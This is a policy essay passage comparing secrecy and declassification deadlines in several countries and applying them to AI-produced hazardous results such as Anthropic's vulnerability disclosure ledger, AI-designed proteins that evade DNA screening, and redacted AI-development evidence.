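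Closing an appeals body also disrupts cases already under way. When the State of Mexico, the region around the capital, lost its own transparency institute, 2,500 requests were left pending for its successors, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Deja desaparición del Infoem 2,500 solicitudes pendientes* (2026).

Mexico's law still sets short time limits, requires a demanding harm test and puts the burden of proof on the agency. But a right to appeal is worth little if the government can replace the people who hear appeals with its own officials. Requesters are better protected if they can also appeal to a separate body. In Mexico they can go to the courts, and Sustaita reports that a court ordered the state lithium company, LitioMx, to disclose information it had reserved. Going to court usually takes more time and money than appealing to an institute, so fewer people will do it.

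### Up to 90 years in Israel

Israel's regulations on access to archives, *תקנות הארכיונים (עיון בחומר ארכיוני המופקד בגנזך)* (Israel State Archives, 2010), set a different closure period for each kind of record. Ordinary government files stay closed for 15 years, foreign affairs files for 25, many defense files for 50 and private personal papers for 70.

The 90-year period covers raw military intelligence and the records of the Shin Bet (domestic intelligence), the Mossad (foreign intelligence), the Atomic Energy Commission and the Institute for Biological Research. The defense minister can add military units if a parliamentary subcommittee approves, and the subcommittee can keep the list of units secret.

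Israel has shortened the wait for ordinary files while lengthening it for intelligence files. The 2010 regulations cut the period for most state files in yearly steps, from 27 years in 2010 to 15 by 2014. The limit for the intelligence services rose from 50 years to 70 in 2010. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised it to 90 in January 2019, according to MERIP, a magazine about the Middle East. A file that the Shin Bet closed in 1949 would have reached its limit in 1999 under the 50-year rule and in 2019 under the 70-year rule, but will now reach it in 2039.

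Haaretz reported that defense officials justified the latest extension by saying that some old files reveal sources and methods the security forces still use, and that others contain information foreign sources supplied on condition that Israel not release it.

These are good reasons to protect particular files, but the rule covers everything the listed agencies produced. The Akevot Institute, an Israeli group that campaigns for open archives, objected to this blanket approach in *Draft bill to extend RAP of Intelligence and other security archives* (2018). It also pointed out that in 2010 the agencies agreed, in return for the longer period, to write procedures for releasing material more than 50 years old. Some did, but they kept the procedures secret and the files closed. The Shin Bet's procedure became public only in summary, after a court petition, according to Akevot Institute (2019).

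Even after a file's restriction period ends, the regulations forbid its release until the body that deposited it, or someone that body authorizes, has examined it. If the body wants to keep the file closed, it must ask the State Archivist. In practice, it can also keep the file closed by not examining it.

Israel's government archives hold more than 2.6 million files that are still sealed past their deadlines, about half in the State Archives and half in the military archive, according to Akevot Institute's *State of Access to Israeli Government Archives* (2026). In 2024, the military archive reviewed 1,515 files for release and opened 1,452, at least in part. At that pace, it would need about 880 years to review its 1.3 million overdue files. Because it opened most of the files it reviewed, the rest probably stay sealed mainly for lack of review, not because their contents are dangerous,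 though the archive may have started with easy files.

Anyone can request a file before its period ends. After consulting the State Archivist, the body that deposited the file should decide within 45 days, though it can extend this deadline. It can refuse if handling the request would take unreasonable resources. A requester can petition the High Court, and after one such case the Shin Bet began offering very limited access. But the two archives' public catalogues list only about a quarter of their file titles, so people often don't know what to request.

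### The Tshwane Principles

The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013) are the nearest thing to an international standard, though they don't bind any government. They are known as the Tshwane Principles, after the South African city where the drafters finished them. Twenty-two organizations and academic centers wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries, along with five international monitors of free expression and human rights. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of lawmakers from across the continent, endorsed them later that year.

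The Principles ask the classifier to name a date, condition or event that ends the secrecy. They call for a law that sets a presumptive maximum period, but don't suggest a number of years. Secrecy can continue past the maximum only in exceptional circumstances and after a new decision by "another decision-maker", who must set a new deadline. The Principles also recommend a law requiring review at least every five years.

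Records should be declassified automatically, without review, "wherever possible". A requester should be able to appeal a refusal, or an agency's failure to respond, to an independent authority that can read the secret material, and then to a court. The authority's organization, funding and operations should be free from the executive's influence. The agency has to prove its case for withholding the record, and a minister's certificate isn't enough proof.

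None of the four countries fully meets this standard. The United States comes closest on automatic declassification, but its nuclear secrets have no end date and ISCAP's members work for the executive. Britain has a fixed deadline and requires outside approval to extend it, and its Commissioner and tribunal come fairly close to the independent review the Principles describe. But its intelligence agencies have a blanket approval and are exempt from information requests, while the Principles say that no public authority should be exempt.

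Mexico's time limits and harm test fit the Principles well, and with INAI it probably came closest to meeting them overall. An appeals body inside a ministry clearly does not meet their requirement of independence. In Israel, the law sets maximum closure periods, but a file can stay closed past its deadline without the new decision the Principles require.

| System | Trigger | Maximum term | Renewal | Who decides on longer secrecy | Appeal |
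|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (permanent records) | Record turns 25 | No final limit | Exemptions, with stricter tests at 50 and 75 years | ISCAP | ISCAP or the courts |
| Britain | Record turns 20 | No final limit | Usually one to ten years at a time | Culture secretary, on the council's advice | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |
| Mexico | Classification, usually after a request | Ten years, with two exceptions | Once, for up to five years | Agency's own committee | Body inside the anti-corruption ministry for federal agencies, then the courts |
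| Israel | Record turns 15 to 90, depending on type | No final limit | By request, though unreviewed files stay closed anyway | State Archivist | High Court |
| Tshwane Principles | Date, condition or event | Presumptive limit set by law | Only in exceptional circumstances | A different decision-maker | Independent authority, then a court |

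## Knowledge produced by AI that is withheld today

Most of the secrets discussed so far belonged to governments, or to private people whose work a government had restricted. AI companies now hold dangerous results of their own, which Obama's order doesn't cover. The company usually decides what to withhold, when to release it and whether anyone may object. Software flaws are a good place to start, because companies that find them already follow published deadlines.

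### A deadline for software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take over a computer. If the finder publishes it immediately, attackers can use it before there is a fix, but if the finder tells no one, users remain exposed to anyone else who discovers it.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder privately reports the flaw to the software's vendor or volunteer maintainers, gives them a fixed time to fix it, and then publishes the details. The standard limit has been 90 days.

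Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced in November 2026 that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

AI prompted the change. Attackers who use AI are more likely to find the same flaw, and they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so secrecy after a patch protects few people. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one.

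Google is phasing in the shorter limits because vendors warned that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared having to fix flaws reported by Google before more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might give up on a deadline they thought impossible.

Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shortened its own 90-day limit. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, which is no longer true. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for a flaw reported in March 2027.

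| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 60 days |
| If a patch comes early | Can publish then, but generally waits 30 days to give full technical details | Still publishes on day 60 |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | 7 days |
| Other extensions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, or longer in "extenuating circumstances" | Only to prevent very widespread harm |
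| What the public sees first | A coded fingerprint, dates and severity | Vendor, product and report date |

Anthropic gives the most serious flaws the shortest period of secrecy, while Nixon's 1972 order gave the most sensitive documents the longest. Anthropic's approach makes sense if attackers may find the flaws anyway, because each day without a repair then risks more harm from a serious flaw than from a minor one. Google ignores severity when it sets deadlines, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

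Both companies decide when to publish the flaws they find. A maintainer can ask Anthropic for more time, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which can add 15 days. But neither policy offers an appeal to anyone outside the company, and the people who use the software have no say.

Google's rule gives it less discretion than Anthropic's. Google has granted five exceptions in 12 years and records them publicly. Anthropic only "aims" to meet its deadlines and can depart from them for any security reason it finds compelling.

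### Proving that a secret existed

Anthropic also publishes evidence of flaws it is still keeping secret, using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a different document that gives the same string.

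Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the process:

1. Anthropic writes a file about the flaw, including the software affected, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function called SHA-3-512 and lists the resulting string in a public ledger.
3. After it reports the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the discovery date and severity ratings to the ledger.
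4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the string in the ledger.

A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the file since it listed the string, but not when it found the flaw. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the string appeared. To prove the date, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger from that time.

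The hash also does not show that the flaw is real or that the ledger is complete. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date, so outsiders cannot check whether the withdrawal was justified.

The technique could work for other dangerous results, but outsiders may be able to guess short answers. If a company hashed a sentence naming one of 1,000 known chemicals, an outsider could hash all 1,000 possible sentences and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it reveals the answer.

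A public hash gives outsiders something more specific to ask about than a Glomar response does, because they can count the secrets and see how old each one is. They still can't argue that a particular secret should be released, because they don't know what it is. Naming the product early, as Google does, is more useful to customers, who can press the vendor for a fix, but it also tells attackers where to look.

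### When repair lags discovery

Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported how the security company VulnCheck had sorted them.

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
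| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's summary page lists 629 patched flaws, or about 12 percent of those reported (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it only occasionally, in large batches.

Fixes are also increasing faster than the ledger suggests, but far more slowly than reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 more fixes between early September and November, while the number of patched flaws on the summary page rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The number of reports on the ledger rose by almost 2,800 in the same period, about 13 for every new patch.

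A deadline can make a company repair a flaw it would rather ignore, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make repairs. Suppose a project receives reports of 100 real flaws a month and can fix 20. Under a 90-day deadline, about 80 unfixed flaws will become public each month. Cutting the deadline to 30 days would make them public two months earlier, but wouldn't reduce their number unless the project started fixing more.

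AI might eventually speed up repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password tested two 2026 models on six complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often closed one route to the flaw and missed others. Six difficult cases don't show how models would do on ordinary flaws, but they suggest why maintainers can't accept every patch that comes with a report.

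If maintainers can't keep up, the finder has to publish unfixed flaws, extend the deadline or report fewer flaws. Anthropic has done the last two.

### Missed deadlines and secrets with no deadline

In June 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) identified ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. The number of overdue flaws has probably grown a lot since. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by May 22, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list, so the 90 days had run out on all of them by August 20. Maintainers had patched only 629 flaws by November, including some reported after May 22. Some of the early reports were duplicates or mistakes, but hundreds of real flaws may have been overdue.

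On November 16 Anthropic acknowledged that some critical and high-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline. It gave the affected maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish the reports after that. Clinton had postponed automatic declassification before its deadline arrived, but Anthropic announced its extension only after the deadlines had passed, so maintainers and the public couldn't tell whether the 90-day limit still applied.

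The delay may well have protected people, because publishing hundreds of serious unfixed flaws could have helped criminals attack hospitals and small businesses. But if the company can postpone publication whenever a deadline looks dangerous, the deadline mainly applies to secrets that were safe to release anyway.

A flaw that Anthropic hasn't reported has no deadline, because the deadline is counted from the day the maintainer receives the report. By November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers after this check. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many more flaws than it has had the capacity to report.

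Reporting all the flaws at once would cause problems for maintainers. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and the company now tries to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. This is considerate, but it keeps the remaining flaws secret for longer, because the disclosure deadline for each flaw starts only when it is reported. The one-year limit on referrals between American agencies has the same weakness.

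The company could instead set a second, longer time limit that starts when it confirms a flaw. If it hadn't reported the flaw within, say, 60 days, it would have to tell an outside coordinator about the flaw and explain the delay. The coordinator could decide which flaws the maintainers should hear about first, but couldn't make them work faster.

Anthropic also gives maintainers unchecked findings if they ask. In October it launched a free scanner for open-source projects because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate findings, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This gets information to maintainers sooner, but the new 30- and 45-day deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

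### How dangerous are the withheld flaws?

Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines depends on independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the withheld result without access to it. Anthropic says this is happening more often but gives no rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, about 9 percent of the 202 fixed flaws the ledger listed at the time.

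That figure could be too low, because it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, including attackers. It could also be too high, since a programmer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting old code. The 1,654 duplicates don't help settle the question, because Anthropic uses that label for flaws its own models found more than once. VulnCheck treated them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws.

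Many of the findings are less dangerous than they first appear. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high-severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

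Anthropic's outside firms agreed with Claude's ratings much more often, in 88 percent of cases. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have some reason to play down its faults. Any rules for withholding other AI results would also have to specify whose danger rating to use. The developer's own model looks like a poor choice if overrating a result's danger keeps it secret for longer.

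Attackers have made little use of the flaws already public. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is a persistent critic of the project, found evidence of attacks using only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This doesn't show that publishing unfixed flaws is safe, because many of the 442 already had patches and some attacks go unnoticed.

### Findings that partners keep to themselves

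The ledger covers only open-source software. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let selected organizations use its Mythos model to look for flaws, in a program called Project Glasswing. Cornelißen notes that if a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the flaw does not appear in the ledger.

At first, Anthropic required partners to keep their findings inside the program. In May it changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, other companies, maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly, according to Quartz (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported that lawmakers had been asking whether the restrictions would hurt other defenders, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive about the restrictions.

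After the change, Anthropic's partners, rather than Anthropic, decide whether to share what they find. The change also shows that a member of Congress can currently contest this kind of secrecy by writing a letter, which the company will probably read. A hospital that runs the affected software has no procedure for contesting it and may not know that anything is being withheld.

### Protein designs that could evade screening

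A patch eventually removes most of the reason to keep a software flaw secret, but biological information may stay dangerous even after defenders respond to it. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for sequences that could produce toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known threats, so DNA for a protein with a different sequence but the same harmful function could get through.

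In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether DNA screening programs could detect proteins of concern that had been altered with AI. They used AI protein-design tools to generate tens of thousands of versions of 72 such proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several programs, some of which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' developers on patches, and the improved software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to still work. They didn't make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

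The researchers published their general method and results but withheld the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to that material. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, described the arrangement when the study came out. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Researchers apply with their identity, institution and intended use, and biosecurity experts review the applications. Successful applicants have to sign a use agreement, which can include a promise not to share the material.

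This gives outsiders more than the software ledger does. A scientist who wants to check the findings can ask for the data without waiting for it to become public, and IBBIS decides the request instead of the company that produced the data. IBBIS has no obvious commercial reason to refuse, but it has reason to be cautious, since people would blame it if an approved applicant misused the data.

The arrangement allows IBBIS to move data to open access when that becomes appropriate, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes. The second provision matters because data could stay restricted for decades, and IBBIS could close before it is released. Microsoft's description doesn't give a date or specific event for opening the data, or mention an appeal for applicants IBBIS rejects. "When appropriate" has the same weakness as "when no longer sensitive" on a classified document,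 because someone still has to decide to review the restriction.

### Redactions about AI development

Developers also withhold information about how they build AI, where the danger of disclosure is harder to separate from the company's own interests. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After seeing internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

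Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion, tell readers that important evidence was missing and give Anthropic's reason. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, and METR can't overrule the redactions the way ISCAP can overrule an agency.

Anthropic's reason for the redaction could be safety, commercial advantage, or both, since the same redaction serves both purposes. If other developers learned how to make faster progress, everyone might have less time to make powerful models safe. Those developers are also Anthropic's competitors, and a company would want to keep a useful research method from them even if it posed no danger.

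One way to tell safety motives from commercial ones is to look at how the company uses the information. A company that thinks a method is dangerous has a reason to limit its own use of it. If it uses the method as fast as it can and only keeps it from rivals, commercial advantage is the simpler explanation. The company could reply that it is more careful than its rivals, but an outside reviewer would need to test that claim.

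Another way to distinguish commercial reasons for secrecy from safety reasons is to ask what would end the secrecy. If a rival published the same method, neither reason would justify much further withholding. If Anthropic stopped competing in that market, the commercial reason would disappear, but the danger might remain. A company that had to name its reason in advance would find it harder to switch to the other later.

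### California's rule for redactions

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage serious risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years.

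The description helps readers tell a commercial redaction from a safety one, since the law treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds. Because the full text is kept, investigators could later check whether the justification was honest. The state's attorney general can sue developers that break the law.

But the developer makes the first decision alone, and the law gives readers no procedure for challenging redactions. The rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't apply to an outside assessment like METR's, or to a dangerous scientific result that a company never mentions.

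The five-year period also works differently from the American 25-year deadline for classified records. When the five years end, the developer can delete the only complete copy, and it doesn't have to publish the redacted text or explain why that text still needs protection.

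## Choosing an end point when the danger does not fade with time

A dangerous AI result, like a nuclear weapon design, may not become safer with age. A method of killing many people that an AI system found in 2027 could be just as usable in 2052, or perhaps easier to use. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that information can become more hazardous over time, for instance when the technique it depends on gets much cheaper.

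Other AI results, such as software flaws that vendors patch quickly, lose most of their danger within weeks, so a 25-year deadline would be far too long for them. Since the age of a result is a poor guide to its danger, whoever sets the end point has to work out what would make the secrecy unnecessary.

### What could end the need for secrecy

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. Just knowing that something is possible can help an imitator. A company that announces a dangerous discovery but withholds the details has therefore revealed part of it, especially if others can ask their own AI systems the same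 question.

The table sorts withheld results by what could end the need for secrecy.

| What could end it | Example | Possible trigger for release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A software flaw | Most users have installed a patch | The patch itself can reveal the flaw |
| Countermeasure | A toxin with no known treatment | An independent laboratory shows that a treatment works | The laboratory may need the withheld data |
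| Independent rediscovery | A method that other AI models can find | Someone else publishes it | Attackers who find it won't say so |
| Nothing foreseeable | A weapon with no plausible defense | None | Secrecy can continue without anyone reconsidering it |

An end point is easy to choose for secrecy about software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it cheaply. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves. Publishing the flaw after giving the vendor some time therefore usually helps defenders more than attackers.

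Many biological weaknesses are different because nobody can patch a human body. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Physical weaknesses can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing a weakness like that warns defenders, but they may not be able to afford the fix.

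Rediscovery is the hardest of these end points to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who can use a result but could not find it themselves. One private rediscovery is therefore a weak reason to publish. If a foreign government's scientists rediscover a method, thousands of less capable people may still be unable to find it.

They also reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the result anyway. If every group reasons this way, all of them will publish, including those that would have preferred everyone to wait. But restraint gets harder as more groups learn the secret. If five companies hold the same result and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one publishes that year is about 41 percent.

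### The toxin that already had a treatment

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the American government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be a new type, which they named type H, in a sample from a sick baby. None of the available antitoxins neutralized it in the team's tests on mice.

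In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery of a new botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal would normally have required. The editors wrote that the sequence would be withheld "until appropriate countermeasures were developed", according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. They tied the end of the secrecy to an event, and they chose a reasonable one.

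But testing the antitoxins required bacteria that Arnon controlled. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Officials from several agencies had also asked for it at a meeting in May 2012. The California department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence because federal agencies asked it to, but later admitted that this was untrue.

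Other scientists couldn't check the claim either. Andreas Rummel, a German researcher who suspected that type H was a hybrid of known toxins, asked for the sequence. He said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

Rummel's suspicion was correct. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that once the CDC had the strain, its scientists found that antitoxin from the national stockpile protected mice. Government scientists published the sequence that December. The CDC's full results followed in June 2015, according to CIDRAP.

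So the sequence was being kept secret until there was a treatment, but apparently one already existed. The sequence was published about 11 months after the CDC received the strain. If the agency had received it in 2011 and worked at the same pace, it would probably have had its answer by the end of 2012, before the journal published anything.

Arnon's caution was understandable, since his tests suggested that the country had no defense. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that his team had used an older, weaker antitoxin. Later findings were mixed. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralize the toxin much less efficiently than the standard types, while *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* found that antibodies against type A neutralized the purified toxin completely. "A countermeasure exists" is therefore too vague to use as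 a trigger. The rule should name the test, the result that counts as success and the laboratory that will run it.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the decision to publish a warning without the sequence. But CIDRAP reported that he thought researchers should have received the sequence confidentially. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold the data, or that a sunset clause could require its eventual release, to prevent scientists from using secrecy against their competitors. Other scientists eventually had to sequence the toxin again.

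### A simple model of when to hold a result

This model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its inputs. Suppose publishing a result would cause harm worth *h* a year and bring benefits worth *b* a year. Keeping it secret costs *c* a year, plus a fixed amount *K* at the start, perhaps for secure storage. Other people rediscover and publish it at a rate of *λ* a year, and a countermeasure arrives at a rate of *μ* a year.

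Each year of secrecy saves *h* − *b* − *c*. Secrecy stops being useful when either rediscovery or a countermeasure arrives, which takes 1/(*λ* + *μ*) years on average. Holding the result is therefore worthwhile if:

(*h* − *b* − *c*)/(*λ* + *μ*) > *K*

Let *h* be 10, *b* 2 and *K* 20, with no yearly cost of secrecy and no prospect of a countermeasure. The answer then depends only on the rediscovery rate.

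| Rediscovery rate (*λ*) | Average wait | Gain from holding | Gain after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 20 years | 160 | 140 |
| 0.4 a year | 2.5 years | 20 | 0 |
| 1 a year | 1 year | 8 | −12 |

The danger is the same in every row, yet the holder should keep the result in the first and publish it in the last.

The model also shows that a deadline based on age can come too early or too late. At a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year, there is a 29 percent chance that nobody has published the result after 25 years. If the rate is constant, the expected wait is still another 20 years, so the secret is worth as much as it was at the start, but a 25-year rule would release it. At a rate of 1, people following the same rule would probably guard a result for more than two decades after it became public.

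In practice, the rediscovery rate won't be constant. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of software security, treats AI as multiplying the rate at which people find flaws. If better AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, a rate of 0.05 would become 0.5, and the gain from holding would fall from 160 to 16, below the fixed cost. A company could therefore be wrong to start withholding a result that it would have been right to withhold less than a year earlier.

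By then, though, the company would already have spent the fixed cost. When it reviews an existing secret, it should ask only whether another year of secrecy would prevent more harm than it costs. Since *h* still exceeds *b* + *c*, under the model it should keep a secret that it shouldn't have taken on. A realistic yearly cost *c*, including the cost of the reviews, would often change that answer.

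### How quickly others find the same thing

The best evidence on rediscovery comes from software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find flaws that another AI system had already discovered in real programs. They found most of these flaws, though no single run did. Repeated scans found more, and splitting the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models missed different flaws.

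The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so their task was easier than searching a whole program. But a determined attacker can scan every file many times, so one failed attempt to rediscover a result is poor evidence that it is safe.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Each of three other models had three attempts at each flaw.

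| Model | Successful attempts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | $3.50 |

GPT-5.5 found three of the six flaws, at about $12 per successful attempt. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger models have come out since that test in May. Still, the result suggests that one model can cheaply find a flaw that another cannot.

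Kimi K2, which found none of them, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months.

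The gap is a little wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Safety Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If a leading public model can find a dangerous result from a simple question, these figures suggest that anyone may be able to find it with an open model within about a year. That would put the rediscovery rate near 1, at which publishing is the better choice in the example. But the estimates compare general ability, and somebody still has to ask the right question. A company that used an unreleased model might have a longer lead. A result that also took months of laboratory work could stay secret much longer, and there is no comparable evidence on how often people rediscover such results.

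Repair times are better known. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, looked at 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. In Google's Chrome browser, flaws found by AI took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix, less time than flaws from other outside reports. These figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so they offer little evidence about the overloaded volunteers in Anthropic's ledger.

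A patch can also temporarily increase the danger. Epoch AI reports that an open model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Secrecy in such cases ends when the developer publishes the fix, but the danger lasts until users install it.

### When defenders need the secret

Secrecy can slow the development of countermeasures, but the simple model assumes that they arrive at the same rate whether or not the result is secret. In the type H case, Lewis and colleagues note that withholding the strain and sequence severely reduced the number of groups able to work on a treatment.

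Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a public result would do harm worth 80 a year until a countermeasure existed. On average, defenders would need two years to develop one after seeing the result, and other people would take 20 years to rediscover and publish it. Withholding the result costs 20. The example leaves out benefits and yearly costs.

| Choice | Expected harm | Fixed cost | Total |
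|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Hold it and tell no one | 160, about 20 years later | 20 | 180 |
| Hold it and tell trusted defenders | About 15 | 20 | About 35 |

If the holder tells no one, defenders can't start work until attackers can. Secrecy then postpones the harm without reducing it, though 20 years may bring other advances that help. If trusted defenders see the result at the start, there is only a one in 11 chance that the public learns of it before the defenders finish. Even if sharing the result tripled the rate at which it became public, the total would be about 57.

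This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but it fails if no defense is possible. In that case, each additional person who knows the secret adds risk without helping the secrecy end sooner.

The model has a different problem with extreme harms. If *h* rises from 10 to 1,000, holding is worthwhile even if rediscovery takes only a year on average, so a holder who can choose the estimate of harm can choose the answer. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case had the same weakness. Lewis and colleagues argue, however, that uncertainty usually favors caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it, and that any information that clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable. A holder who relies on uncertainty to justify secrecy should therefore try to reduce that uncertainty.

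### The case for never releasing a result

Some information may have no acceptable use. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, imagines someone discovering a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Using it would be wrong for any purpose. He argues that spreading the information is also wrong if there is no other reason to spread it. On this view, a release date would make no sense, because using the method would be just as wrong in 100 years.

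Müller admits he has no argument against someone who values free information above everything its use might destroy, but few people hold that view. A better objection is that very little information has only wrong uses. The type H sequence could have helped someone make a poison, but it also helped scientists discover that they already had a treatment. Even a method of killing everyone might show defenders what to watch for, which would be a reason to tell a few of them but hardly a reason to publish it online.

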